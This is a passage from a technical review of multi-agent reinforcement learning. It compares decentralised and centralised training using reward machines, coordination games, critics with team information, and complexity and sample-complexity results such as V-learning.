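In the buttons task, the more frequent rewards come mainly from the simulation. Agents 2 and 3 finish their own machines at Red, but on the real grid Red cannot happen before Yellow and Green. Rewarding a centralised learner for each agent's part would therefore bring its first reward only one event earlier, at Red instead of Goal. Under DQPRM, agent 3 can practise walking to the red button from the first episode, because the simulation opens its path. A centralised learner in a simulator could get a similar benefit by starting some episodes at later stages, but none of the three groups tried this.

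The centralised learners in the grid experiments were also weak baselines, because they did not exploit the agents' independent dynamics. These experiments include no learner that uses this factored structure, and no neural method such as QMIX with access to the state of the team's reward machine.

The effect of causal knowledge is easier to isolate, because Corazza and colleagues also gave the causal diagram to the centralised learner. The diagram improved both centralised and decentralised training, so it does not by itself explain the advantage of decentralised training in the Generator Task.

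### Separating the causes

Three further comparisons would show where the saving comes from. Each would change one feature and keep the task, reward machines and exploration method the same.

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| More frequent rewards | A joint table with the team's reward, against a joint table with the sum of the agents' projected rewards |
| Smaller tables | A joint table with projected rewards, against separate tables with projected rewards, with the whole team present in both cases |
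| Absent teammates | Separate tables trained with the whole team present, against separate tables trained alone |

The existing experiments change all three features at once. Comparing joint and separate tables is most directly relevant to the argument about the joint state space, and comparing team and solo training would show the effect of removing the teammates.

Any saving in samples comes from dividing the task and simulating the teammates, whether one computer does the learning or several. A single program could hold all the separate tables, simulate the confirmations and make exactly the same updates as DQPRM, so it would need exactly as many samples.

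No published experiment appears to make all three comparisons on a task with a reward machine. The closest study from 2026, *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026), compared independent Q-learning with a central learner that keeps one table for each team's joint actions. Two predators chased two prey on a grid for 200,000 episodes, with ten runs of each condition. The central learner did worse as predator and as prey. Differences were significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on a five-by-five grid and in all 24 on an eight-by-eight grid.

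They also trained independent learners on the team's summed reward, which separates the effect of a shared reward from that of a joint table. On the small grid, when predators and prey were equally fast, the shared reward made episodes 3.3 steps longer and the joint table added another 4.3 steps. On the larger grid, the joint table made no measurable difference in five of six settings.

The independent learners also observed the positions of all four animals, so these results do not show how much extra training a joint state space requires. The learners had fewer actions to learn about in each state, 5 instead of 25, but just as many states. A single predator could catch prey, so the task did not require teamwork.

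On the larger grid, the winner changed in four of six settings depending on whether the independent learners broke ties between equally valued actions by taking the first on the list or picking one at random. The tie-breaking rule mattered because the agents had visited only about half of the possible states, most of them once or twice, and were still choosing mainly among actions they had never tried. Ties are also common in tasks with reward machines, because every value stays at zero until the first reward arrives. Softmax exploration breaks these ties at random during training, but test episodes that always take the best action need a separate rule. Atif and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much of the state space the agents have covered and use the same tie-breaking rule for every method.

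Some apparent disagreements about sample efficiency arise because papers use "centralised" differently. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralised training as more data-efficient and says that independent Q-learning usually takes more iterations to converge. But it uses "centralised" to mean that all the agents share one network, which takes one agent's observation at a time. This network never has to process the joint state space, and it learns from every agent's experience. Sharing a network is better than training separate ones when the agents have similar roles, but the paper acknowledges that a shared network specialises less well when their roles differ.

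The number of training steps also does not measure how good the final policy is. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) measured policy quality for the maintenance of four-component systems in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They kept the systems small enough to compute a nearly optimal centralised policy for comparison. They produced the decentralised policies with several deep-learning methods, some of which used the whole team's information during training.

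When the system needed all four components to work, these policies cost on average 0.3 per cent more than the centralised one. When it needed only one, they cost on average 10.3 per cent more, and even the best method cost 6.3 per cent more. Each agent's job is clear when every component is essential, but with spare components the agents have to coordinate on which to maintain and which to neglect, and that is harder with only local information.

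## When agents interfere with one another

DQPRM trains each agent without its teammates, which works only if they would not have changed how the agent moves. Shah and colleagues designed the Repairs task to break this assumption. Three robots share a 7-by-12 grid. Any two must meet at headquarters, which then signals a red and a yellow station that repairs are coming. The team must visit both stations, in either order. Both lie in a hazardous region that only one robot can occupy at a time.

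Suppose robot 3 has to visit the yellow station and robot 2 the red one. Robot 3 reaches its station first, and its reward machine enters its final state. Robot 3 can earn no more reward, so it has no reason to move, and robot 2 cannot enter the region. The team would never finish, even though each robot would succeed in every solo episode.

The bisimilarity test cannot detect this problem, because the team's reward machine has no event for entering or leaving the region. A designer who knew about the region could add one, but in the Repairs task nobody knows in advance that the region exists.

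The unknown region also affects which division of the task is best. In one valid division, robots 1 and 2 meet at headquarters and robot 2 then visits both stations. In another, robots 1 and 3 meet at headquarters, robot 2 visits the yellow station and leaves the region, and robot 3 visits the red one. The second is faster on this map, but it is impossible to tell that from the reward machine.

### Learning the division during training

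Shah and colleagues' method, LOTaD (Learning Optimal Task Decompositions), tries out several divisions of the task while the agents learn. Before training, it lists the divisions that pass the bisimilarity test, scores them, and keeps the ten best as candidates. A division scores well if each agent has few events to observe and the agents' event sets are similar in size.

At the start of each episode it picks one candidate, and all the agents train together on the parts that this candidate gives them. It then updates an estimate for each part,

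V = r_H + α r_{H−1} + α² r_{H−2} + …

where r_H is the agent's reward in the latest episode with that part and α is a decay rate below 1. Recent episodes count for more because they reflect the current policy. With an α of 0.9, for example, a success ten episodes ago counts for 0.35 of a success now.

A candidate's score is the average of its agents' estimates. LOTaD chooses between candidates using an upper confidence bound, a standard rule for choosing between options of unknown value, because always choosing the highest score would keep the team on whichever division the agents learned first. The rule adds a bonus to each score, usually of the form β√(ln N / n), where N is the number of episodes so far and n is the number that used this candidate. Rarely tried candidates get a large bonus, which shrinks as the team tries them.

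The average success rate can be misleading when robots block one another, as in Repairs. If two robots always finish but the third never gets past them, the average is 0.67 even though the team always fails. A division under which all three robots finish in half of the episodes and none finish in the rest averages only 0.5.

LOTaD deals with blocking in two other ways. Each agent's policy takes the state of the team's machine as input, along with the agent's own observation, the chosen division and the state of its own projected machine. Each agent also gets a small reward when the whole team finishes, on top of its main reward for its own part. Robot 3 can therefore detect that the red station still needs a visit, and the team reward gives it an incentive to leave the region.

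This loses some of the benefit of local event sets. The team's machine can change state on any event, so every agent needs to know about events outside its own set during execution.

Shah and colleagues tested LOTaD in five environments:

| Environment | Task | Do agents get in each other's way? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Meet at headquarters, then visit two stations | Yes |
| Cooperative Buttons | Neary and colleagues' buttons task | No |
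| Four-Buttons | Two agents press four buttons, yellow before red | No |
| Cramped-Corridor | Two cooks make and deliver onion soup, with the pot at the end of a narrow corridor | Yes |
| Asymmetric-Advantages | The same soup, with the cooks in separate rooms that hold different supplies | No |

The experiments compared LOTaD with two baselines over five runs each. One baseline, ATAD, uses the same scoring rule to choose a single division of the task before training, and breaks ties arbitrarily. The other gives every agent the whole task. All three methods used PPO. LOTaD earned the highest reward in every environment, and giving every agent the whole task earned the lowest because its reward was so rare. ATAD's results varied widely, since many divisions tied for the top score and only some of them suited the map. The plotted reward for LOTaD is that of its best candidate at each point in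 training, which slightly overstates its performance.

Without the team's machine in the policy's input, LOTaD was largely unable to complete the Repairs task. It learned more slowly and less stably in Cramped-Corridor, with no significant change in the other three environments. The team reward alone was therefore not enough in Repairs, where each agent also had to know what its teammates still had to do.

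The number of candidate divisions also mattered. In ten runs on Four-Buttons, a very small set of candidates often left out the good divisions, while a very large set took too long to explore. None of these experiments included a learner that chooses joint actions, so they measure how much a good division helps but not its advantage over a centralised policy.

### Agents that know one another's tasks

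LOTaD learns one team task at a time. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2026) instead train a team to carry out tasks it receives only at the start of an episode. Each agent gets its own automaton, which encodes a task such as "reach token 6 and then token 8". The tokens are in rooms separated by doors, and a door stays open only while an agent stands on its button or in the doorway.

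Every agent's policy takes as input the whole state of the grid and the remaining part of every agent's automaton. When agent 1 reaches token 6, its automaton shrinks to "reach token 8", so the policies don't need a memory of past events. A pretrained network turns each automaton into a list of numbers and gives similar tasks similar numbers.

The team earns a reward only when all the agents have finished. To show each agent what it has contributed, Yalcinkaya and colleagues add a shaping reward

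F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where Φ is 1 if the agent has completed its own automaton and 0 otherwise. Over an episode of T steps, all the terms in the middle cancel and the discounted total is γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If Φ returns to 0 at the end of the episode, an agent that starts with an unfinished task gains nothing overall. It receives a reward on finishing and pays it back later, so shaping speeds up learning without changing which team policy is best. The printed definition omits this reset. Without it, an agent would keep a bonus for finishing its own task in an episode that the team failed.

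In their experiments, teams trained without the shaping reward found poor solutions at best, even when the agents could observe one another's tasks. Together with LOTaD's result in Repairs, this suggests that agents that interfere with one another need both knowledge of their teammates' tasks and a signal for their own contribution.

With both, two agents completed 82 per cent of randomly generated tasks in one layout, and four agents completed 74 per cent in a larger one. Without the pretrained network, the four-agent rate fell to 57 per cent. The agents had trained on automata with at most five states. On simple visiting tasks whose automata had up to ten states, two agents succeeded 68 per cent of the time and four agents 48 per cent.

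The trained agents also helped one another in ways they could not have learned in solo training. One agent stood in a doorway to hold it open while its teammate caught up. In another episode, an agent with no task of its own pressed a button so that its teammate could take a short cut through the next room. However, this approach requires every agent to observe the full state and every task, so the policies act separately but use the same information as a centralised policy.

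Hierarchies of reward machines are another approach to interdependent agents. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (2024), Zheng and Yu break a task into subtasks and assign each to a small group of agents. Agents that depend on one another can then learn together without involving the whole team.

### Teammates as a moving target

When agents train together, each agent's environment changes as its teammates learn, a problem called non-stationarity. DQPRM avoids it by simulating teammates, but agents that get in each other's way have to meet during training, so the problem returns. Exploration makes this problem worse, because a teammate's random move can spoil the result of a good action.

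An agent also cannot tell from a low reward alone whether it chose badly, a teammate made an incompatible choice, or an opponent played well, as Martinez, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models*.

The climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, reduces the problem to a single decision. Two agents each choose A, B or C without observing the other's choice, and both receive the reward in the table. Each average is the expected reward for a choice if the other agent chooses at random.

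| Agent 1 chooses | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses C | Agent 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Agent 2's average | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The best outcome is 11, when both agents choose A. But untrained agents choose more or less at random, so each one learns the average payoff of each action, which is highest for C. Both agents move to C and earn 5. Agent 2 then does better by switching to B, for 6, and after that agent 1 does better by switching to B as well, for 7.

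The agents stay at B because an agent that tries A while its partner chooses B gets −30. If each agent chooses at random in one step out of ten, both choose A only once in 900 steps on average. If agent 2 chose only between A and B, A would be agent 1's best choice only when agent 2 chose it more than 77 per cent of the time. Both choosing A is the better outcome, and it would be stable if the agents reached it, because neither would have a reason to leave unless its partner chose at random more than half of the time.

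The game also shows non-stationarity. Its rules never change, but the value of action A to agent 1 depends on how agent 2 currently behaves. A is worth −6.3 while agent 2 chooses at random, 0 once agent 2 has moved to C, and −30 once it has moved to B. A learner that reuses stored experience will mix all three values. Bhustali and colleagues suggest that such old experience is one reason for the erratic results of an independent method they tested.

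Learning the value of every joint action does not solve the problem by itself. Claus and Boutilier also studied agents that do this. Such an agent would have the 11 in its table, but it still chooses its own action by averaging over what it expects its partner to do. Atif and Atif note that this average is close to what an independent learner estimates, which is why the two kinds of agent often performed alike.

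Bhustali and colleagues ran nine deep-learning methods on the climbing game, with 25 rounds per episode and 30 training runs per method. The best possible total per episode was 275. Two methods that choose both actions jointly reached it consistently. A method that trains separate policies with a team-wide critic usually ended at 175, or 7 per round. Value decomposition networks (VDN), which represent the team's value as a sum of one term per agent, reached at most 150, or 6 per round.

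### What a critic with team information adds

A critic with the whole team's information, as in centralised training with decentralised execution, may still not lead the agents to the 11, because each agent adjusts its policy by the critic's estimates averaged over whatever its partner happens to do.

Suppose agent 2 chooses at random and agent 1 tries A. Once trained, a critic that takes only agent 1's action as input always returns −6.3. A centralised critic, which takes both actions, returns 11, −30 or 0, depending on agent 2's choice. These values also average −6.3, but their standard deviation is 17. Lyu and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021. If both kinds of critic have fully learned their values, they give the same expected policy gradient (the direction in which the policy changes), but the centralised critic's gradient has equal or higher variance.

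A centralised critic has an advantage while it is still learning. In the climbing game, the value it has to learn for agent 1 choosing A and agent 2 choosing B is −30 throughout training, whereas a local critic's value for A has to change every time agent 2 changes its behaviour. Team information therefore gives the critic a steadier target but makes the policy's updates noisier. Some methods, such as MAPPO (a version of PPO with a centralised critic), give the critic the state but no actions. In a game without states, such a critic outputs a single number and cannot help the agents coordinate.

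Another problem appears during execution, when the critic is gone, because in training it may have rewarded behaviour that depends on things the agent cannot observe. To reduce this problem, *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh, 2026) uses one critic to evaluate the situation twice at each step, once from the full state and once from only the part the agent can observe. If both evaluations agree on whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, the agent learns from the local one. Otherwise, the method mixes in the evaluation from the full state.

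TANDEM had a higher average reward than all six established methods it was compared with in eight of nine settings. In the smaller of two search tasks, for example, it scored 3.70 against 2.63 for MAPPO, the next best. The nine settings involved short-range sensors, noisy observations, or firefighters who leave to refill while fires appear and spread.

Its success depends little on the mixing. When Saleh Abadi and colleagues made the agents learn from the local evaluation alone, the reward fell significantly in only one of the six settings where agents lacked information, from 290 to 273 in a wildfire task. In both search tasks it rose slightly. Nearly all of the method's success therefore came from a critic that learns from team information but judges each agent on what that agent can observe. Each method was trained with only one random seed, so the results do not show how much performance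 would vary between training runs.

Martinez and colleagues collect team information only before learning begins. They restart a simulator many times from the same moment, let one agent try each of its possible actions, and record how teammates and opponents respond. They then train a model on these records to predict the short-term consequences of each action from the agent's own history. During learning, each agent consults a fixed copy of the model and exchanges nothing with the others. Over 30 runs on each of three tasks, this method beat the strongest fully decentralised baseline by 10.7, 6.5 and 0.3 points on a normalised scale. It still depends on central information, because the simulator must contain the whole team.

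### Independent learners against team-trained ones

In 2020, de Witt and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent's critic uses only local observations. IPPO matched or beat joint-training methods such as QMIX on several maps of a StarCraft benchmark, although researchers had long assumed that independent learners could not compete with methods that use team information. In 2021, Yu and colleagues found that multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) was also competitive on several benchmarks. These studies made PPO a standard baseline, but they compared methods only with one another, so they could not show how far any of them was from the best possible policy.

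Bhustali and colleagues' maintenance study measured how far its agents' policies were from a computed, nearly optimal centralised policy. Each of the four components can be undamaged, damaged or failed, and its agent can do nothing, inspect it or repair it, which gives 81 joint conditions and 81 joint actions. The components wear out independently, so one agent's actions do not change the condition of another's component. The agents interfere only through two shared costs, a large penalty if the system fails and a fixed charge for sending out a repair team.

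The next table gives the extra cost of each method's best run out of ten, relative to the computed policy. The last column is for a system that works as long as at least one of its components works.

| Method | Input to the policy | Critic or value function in training | All four needed | One needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAC | All components, joint action | Team-wide | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| DCMAC | All components, own action | Team-wide | 0.3% | 6.8% |
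| IACC | Own component | Team-wide | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| MAPPO | Own component | Team-wide | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| QMIX | Own component | Team-wide | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| VDN | Own component | Team-wide | −0.1% | 15.4% |
| IPPO | Own component | Local | 0.2% | 8.6% |
| IAC | Own component | Local | 1.2% | 14.9% |

(The negative figure is within the error of the simulation.)

JAC and DCMAC are both actor-critic methods that give the policy information on all four components. JAC chooses the four actions together, whereas DCMAC chooses each one separately, and this alone raises the extra cost from 1.0 to 6.8 per cent. IACC's agents observe only their own components and do no worse than DCMAC's. So for the better methods, the loss comes mainly from choosing actions separately, not from missing information. A team-wide critic also made little difference, as MAPPO did slightly better than IPPO here but slightly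 worse when the system needed two components.

The best plan for the last column is to maintain components 1 and 2 and let the other two, which cost more to repair, fail. DCMAC's best policy maintained only component 2. IACC's agents 1 and 2 each made a repair every five steps, three steps apart, although neither could observe the time or the other's component.

An example shows why VDN does badly when components are redundant. Suppose two components have both failed, each repair costs 10, and system failure costs 100. If one working component is enough, the rewards are −100 for no repair, −10 for one and −20 for both. If the system needs both components, they are −100, −110 and −20. VDN's sum has to fit all four joint actions at once. If it gives them equal weight, each agent's preference depends on averages over its partner's actions, as in the climbing game:

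| System needs | Average if the agent repairs | Average if it does nothing | Advantage of repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | −15 | −55 | 40 |
| Both components | −65 | −105 | 40 |

The advantage is the same in both systems, so both agents always repair. Repairing both components is right when the system needs both, but wastes 10 when it needs only one.

MAPPO and IPPO trained for 20 million steps, and the other methods for 2.5 million. Even in the last column, every learned policy was much cheaper than the best fixed inspection schedule, which cost 39 per cent more than the computed policy.

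In Atif and Atif's predator-prey experiments, predators with a central learner took up to 18 more steps to make their captures than independent ones. This was partly because each central agent chose its action by averaging the joint table over its partner's five possible actions, which lost some of the table's information about which actions worked well together.

Atif and Atif therefore also ran a version in which both predators take the best joint action in the table. On the small grid, with prey faster than the predators and no limit on stamina, this cut the capture time by 42 per cent, from 40.8 steps to 23.7, in all ten runs. In the other small-grid settings, it helped little or slowed the predators down. On the larger grid, it made them 6 to 15 per cent slower in every setting.

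The likely reason is that the team had tried too few joint actions. In 14 to 27 per cent of state visits on the small grid, it had never tried the joint action that its table rated best. On the larger grid, the figure was 80 to 94 per cent. Untried actions start at a value of zero and most rewards are negative, so the table often rated an untried action best. A central learner can avoid the averaging problem of the climbing game only after it has sampled the joint actions.

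The study also measured coordination directly. In 20 of 24 comparisons on the small grid, trained predators were together at a capture more often than random predators facing the same prey. But they usually came from the same side, and a pair captured significantly more than its members' separate contributions would predict in only two of the 24 comparisons. Both pairs were independent learners. Central learners that averaged over their partner never met this standard for coordination on either grid.

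The agents received extra rewards for closing in on prey or keeping away from predators. Without these rewards, at equal speeds, the difference between central and independent teams shrank to at most 1.4 steps, which limits how far the results generalise. A task like Repairs, which the agents cannot complete without making room for one another, might also favour a central learner more than this predator-prey task, in which a single predator can capture prey.

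### Centralising only where agents depend on each other

In most teams, some agents affect others, but not every agent affects every other. Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how to work out whose information each agent's critic needs. Their method starts from three lists for each agent: whose states and actions affect its next state, whom it observes, and whose states and actions affect its reward. They combine the lists into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities directly influence which others from one step to the next. Tracing the arrows backwards from an agent's future rewards gives its value dependency set, the agents whose present states and actions can affect those rewards.

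Suppose three rooms lie in a row, and each room's controller observes and earns rewards for only its own temperature. Heat passes through the walls, so heating room 3 affects room 2 at the next step and room 1 a step later. Room 1's critic therefore needs information about all three rooms. It doesn't need information about rooms on another floor, however many there are, if no heat flows between the floors. If the agents' dynamics, observations and rewards are fully independent, each critic needs information about only its own agent, which is the case that separate training assumes.

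Syed and Bai prove that the critic loses nothing by ignoring agents outside the relevant sets, and that policy updates then have lower variance than with a fully centralised critic. The proof assumes unbiased critics, and the variance comparison also requires the smaller critic to be no noisier than the larger one. This controller's actions do not affect rewards on another floor, so including those rewards only adds noise.

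The method was tested with 15 runs on each of three problems and compared with established methods that use centralised critics. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Problem | Exact dependency sets | Sets cut off after two steps | MADDPG, a standard method with centralised critics | Best of all the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 warehouses | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
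| 40 warehouses | −13.7 | −13.7 | −18.1 | −14.7 |
| 40 heating zones on two floors | −161 | −174 | −1,312 | −356 |

In a separate test with nine warehouses, the method reached −0.24 after 6,000 iterations. Giving every critic the whole team's information, with everything else unchanged, lowered the result to −0.78. This is the most direct evidence that giving each critic a smaller set of information helps.

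The 40-warehouse result needs a different explanation, because the warehouses form a ring in which each affects its neighbours. Over time every warehouse affects every other, so the exact sets contain the whole team. The exact method still beat the baselines, probably because each of its critics estimates one agent's reward rather than the team's total. Ignoring influences beyond two steps made the sets smaller and learning faster, and the final result was almost as good. In the heating problem, the same shortcut made the final result about 8 per cent worse.

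The method requires the designer to know which agents affect which others. A designer can realistically know this for rooms that share a wall, but not for the hazardous region in Repairs, which the robots discover only by entering it. Even if the designer knew about the region, any robot might enter it and block any other, so every robot's dependency set would contain the whole team. Syed and Bai leave the problem of learning these dependencies from data to future work.

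## What is proved about independent learners in general

DQPRM needs a task that passes a test in advance, and Syed and Bai's method needs a designer who knows which agents affect which others. Theorists have also studied teams that meet neither condition. Some results concern how much computation it takes to plan for agents with different information, and others concern how many samples agents need when each learns independently.

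### Planning for agents with different information

A planner already knows the transition probabilities and rewards and only has to compute a good policy. If every agent observes the joint state, this takes time polynomial in the number of joint states. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first appeared in 2000) that planning is far harder when each agent must act on its own observations.

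When two or more agents each receive an observation at every step and choose actions from the history of their own observations, deciding whether any set of policies earns at least a given reward is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. A NEXP-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

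The number of possible histories is one source of the difficulty. An agent that receives one of two observations at each step has 1,024 possible histories after ten steps. If it has five actions, it can assign an action to each of those histories in 5¹⁰²⁴ ways, or about 10⁷¹⁶.

The other source is the agents' ignorance of one another, which the proof exploits with a puzzle about tiling a large square grid so that neighbouring tiles match. In the team's version, the environment picks two positions at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its own position. The team loses a point if the positions are the same and the tiles differ, or if the positions are adjacent and the tiles don't match. Neither agent knows the other's position, so the team is sure to avoid losing a point only if both agents follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid. For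 a grid with 1,024 rows and columns, that tiling has about a million tiles, although the task lasts only about 40 steps.

The problem stays NEXP-complete even when the agents' observations together determine the state. The buttons task meets this condition, because the agents' positions and the states of their machines together determine the team's situation. Accepting an approximate solution doesn't help in the worst case either, according to a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues.

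### How independence lowers the complexity

*Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) studies teams in which no agent can affect or detect another's local state and each agent fully observes its own. An agent's past observations then contain nothing useful about its teammates, so it needs only its current local state and the time to choose each action. With two local states, ten steps and five actions, an agent has 5²⁰ policies, or about 95 trillion, instead of the 10⁷¹⁶ it would have if its choices could depend on all its past observations.

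Planning for such a team is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed joint policy quickly, but no known method always finds the best one quickly. The problem is still hard because the reward can depend on several agents together. If the reward also splits into a separate reward for each agent, the problem becomes N separate Markov decision processes, which can be solved in polynomial time.

In an example from Becker and colleagues, two Mars rovers can reach a site whose data are worth 9, and a second copy of the data adds nothing. If the other rover will collect the data with probability P, a visit by this rover is worth 9 − 9P to the team. A rover that planned alone would count the full 9 and might waste its time there. The other rover's policy affects which policy is best for this rover only through such probabilities, so their algorithm computes every policy of one rover that is best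 for some combination of these probabilities. It then finds the other rover's best policy for each one.

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, which first appeared in 2004, identify an easier case, in which a team with independent movements and observations has a single goal state and every move carries the same penalty. Each agent should then minimise its own expected number of steps to its part of the goal. The first half of the rendezvous task has this form, so the agents lose nothing by ignoring one another on the way to the meeting cell. If there are several possible meeting cells, the planner can compute the agents' routes to each one and choose the best cell for the whole team. This is optimal as long as no agent would gain by changing its goal on the way.

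Free communication also makes planning easier. If the agents can tell one another everything they observe, and their observations together determine the state, the team can plan as one agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes partial observation and decentralisation as each costing one complexity class:

| What the agents observe | Complexity of finding the best policy |
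|---|---|
| Everyone observes the joint state | P-complete |
| Everyone has the same incomplete observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Each agent has its own incomplete observations | NEXP-complete |
| Each agent observes only its own state, with independent movements and observations | NP-complete |
| The same, with one goal state and equal costs | P-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and researchers believe the hardest of them take exponential time.

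The independence condition in the last two rows is stricter than the one DQPRM relies on, and it rules out the buttons task, where agent 1's press opens a path for agent 2. DQPRM needs little computation for such tasks because it doesn't search for the best joint policy, but for the same reason its agents can fail to meet when there are two possible meeting cells.

### V-learning

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that each agent can run without knowing how many other agents there are or what they do. Episodes last H steps and the environment has S states. Each agent's reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and rewards may differ between agents. Every agent observes the full state but only its own actions and rewards.

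For each state and step, a V-learning agent stores one estimate of the reward still to come and a probability of choosing each of its own actions. It doesn't need a table of values for joint actions, which would grow exponentially with the number of agents, or for its own actions, which would go out of date as its teammates learn.

An adversarial bandit algorithm adjusts these probabilities. It repeatedly chooses among a few actions whose payoffs may change arbitrarily between rounds, yet still guarantees an average payoff close to that of the best single action in hindsight. The agent therefore needs no model of its teammates.

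When an agent reaches state s at step h, it does the following:

1. It draws an action from its probabilities for s and h, receives a reward r and observes the next state s′.
2. It adds one to t, the number of times it has been in s at step h.
3. It updates its value for s and h:

V_h(s) ← (1 − α_t) V_h(s) + α_t [ r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β_t ]

4. If the result exceeds H + 1 − h, the largest reward still possible, it uses that number instead.
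5. It passes the loss [H − r − V_{h+1}(s′)] / H for the chosen action to the bandit algorithm for s and h, which updates the probabilities.

In a ten-step episode, for example, an action that earns nothing now but leads to a state worth 7 has a loss of 0.3.

The bonus β_t encourages exploration by raising the estimated values of states that the agent has rarely visited. The learning rate α_t is (H + 1)/(H + t). With H = 10, the hundredth visit gets a weight of 0.1, ten times its weight in a plain average. Recent visits get more weight because earlier visits relied on less accurate estimates for later states.

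After training, the agents at each step draw an earlier visit to the current state at random and use the probabilities they had then instead of their latest ones. They must all draw the same visit, so they share a random seed before they start to act. They exchange nothing during training.

Jin and colleagues prove that this joint policy is within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium after about

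H⁵SA / ε²

episodes, ignoring logarithms. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by abandoning the joint policy alone. A is the number of actions of the agent that has the most. An earlier centralised method by Liu and colleagues needed H⁴S²(A₁ × … × A_N)/ε² episodes for the same goal. With ten agents and five actions each, V-learning's bound contains a factor of 5 where the earlier one contains 9.8 million.

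### Joint states remain

V-learning removes the exponential growth in joint actions but not in joint states, because S counts every combination of the agents' local states. On the buttons grid, each additional agent multiplies S × A by 100, compared with 500 for the full joint table:

| Number of agents | Joint states × joint actions | Joint states × one agent's actions | Separate tables |
|---|---|---|---|
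| 3 | 125 million | 5 million | 1,500 |
| 10 | about 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 5,000 |

No algorithm can remove the dependence on S in general, because every learner needs at least on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes in the worst case. This is the episodic form of the tabular lower bound for a single agent.

V-learning also needs every agent to observe the joint state, so its agents learn separately but aren't limited to observing local event sets. Jin and colleagues don't cover partial observation. If an agent observed only its own position, it would keep one value for many different joint states, and the proof would no longer hold.

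### An equilibrium can be bad for the team

In a *Nash equilibrium*, any randomness in the agents' policies is independent, and no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* also allows the agents to coordinate through shared randomness, and no agent can gain by switching alone to a policy chosen before it learns the result of the shared draw.

Suppose two agents each earn a reward of 1 if they meet at cell A, 0.1 if they meet at cell B and nothing if they miss each other. Both go to A when a shared coin lands heads and to B when it lands tails, so they earn 0.55 on average. If one agent always goes to A instead, it meets its partner half of the time and earns 0.5 on average. If it always goes to B, it earns 0.05. Neither change increases its average reward, so following the coin is a coarse correlated equilibrium, although both agents would earn more if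 they ignored the coin and always met at A. Always meeting at B is also an equilibrium, and it earns a tenth of the best reward.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* that such an equilibrium may not match the best policy for a cooperative team, and that this makes their results hard to compare with those of methods that look for the best joint policy.

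The weaker goal also makes V-learning's bound possible. Suppose ten agents each choose once among five actions, and only one of the 9.8 million joint actions earns a reward. Any learner, centralised or not, has to try about half of them on average to find it. But if at least two agents are choosing wrongly, no agent can earn the reward by changing only its own action, so the team is in equilibrium with a reward of 0. V-learning may stop there and still satisfy its guarantee.

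### Replacing states with features

V-learning's final policy depends on the history of the episode as well as the current state. A 2022 algorithm by Daskalakis and colleagues produces a policy that depends only on the current state and step, but needs about H¹¹S³A/ε³ episodes. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) and *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) independently reduced this to H⁶S²A/ε². Both algorithms store the team's earlier policies and rerun them to collect fresh data, so the data for each update come from known, fixed behaviour even though the agents keep changing.

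Both groups also extended their methods to state spaces too large for a table. Each agent describes the state and its own action with d numbers, called features, and estimates its Q-value as a weighted sum of them. The features need not include the teammates' actions, because the Q-value is an average over what the teammates do. Dai, Cui and Du (2024), in *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation*, and Fan and colleagues then improved the bounds:

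| Method | Samples needed, up to logarithms of other quantities | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | N⁴H¹⁰d⁴ / ε⁴ | Halving ε takes 16 times the data |
| Wang and colleagues | N²H⁶d⁴A⁵ / ε² | Five actions give a factor of 3,125 |
| Dai and colleagues | N⁴H⁶d⁵ log S / ε² | High powers of N and d |
| Fan and colleagues | N²H⁶d³ / ε², times the smaller of A and (log S)/d | Needs a simulator that can return to earlier states |

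With 100 positions per agent, S = 100^N grows exponentially with the number of agents N, but log S = N log 100 grows only linearly. If d stays small as the team grows, these bounds therefore do not grow exponentially.

Whether d can stay small depends on the task. If an agent's rewards and movements depend only on its own position, 500 features are enough, one for each combination of position and move. If the agent's value depends arbitrarily on its teammates' positions, it needs a feature for every combination of joint state and its own action, so d again grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues also warn that the set of policies must be limited, because the problem becomes "essentially tabular" if the features have to fit the values of every possible policy.

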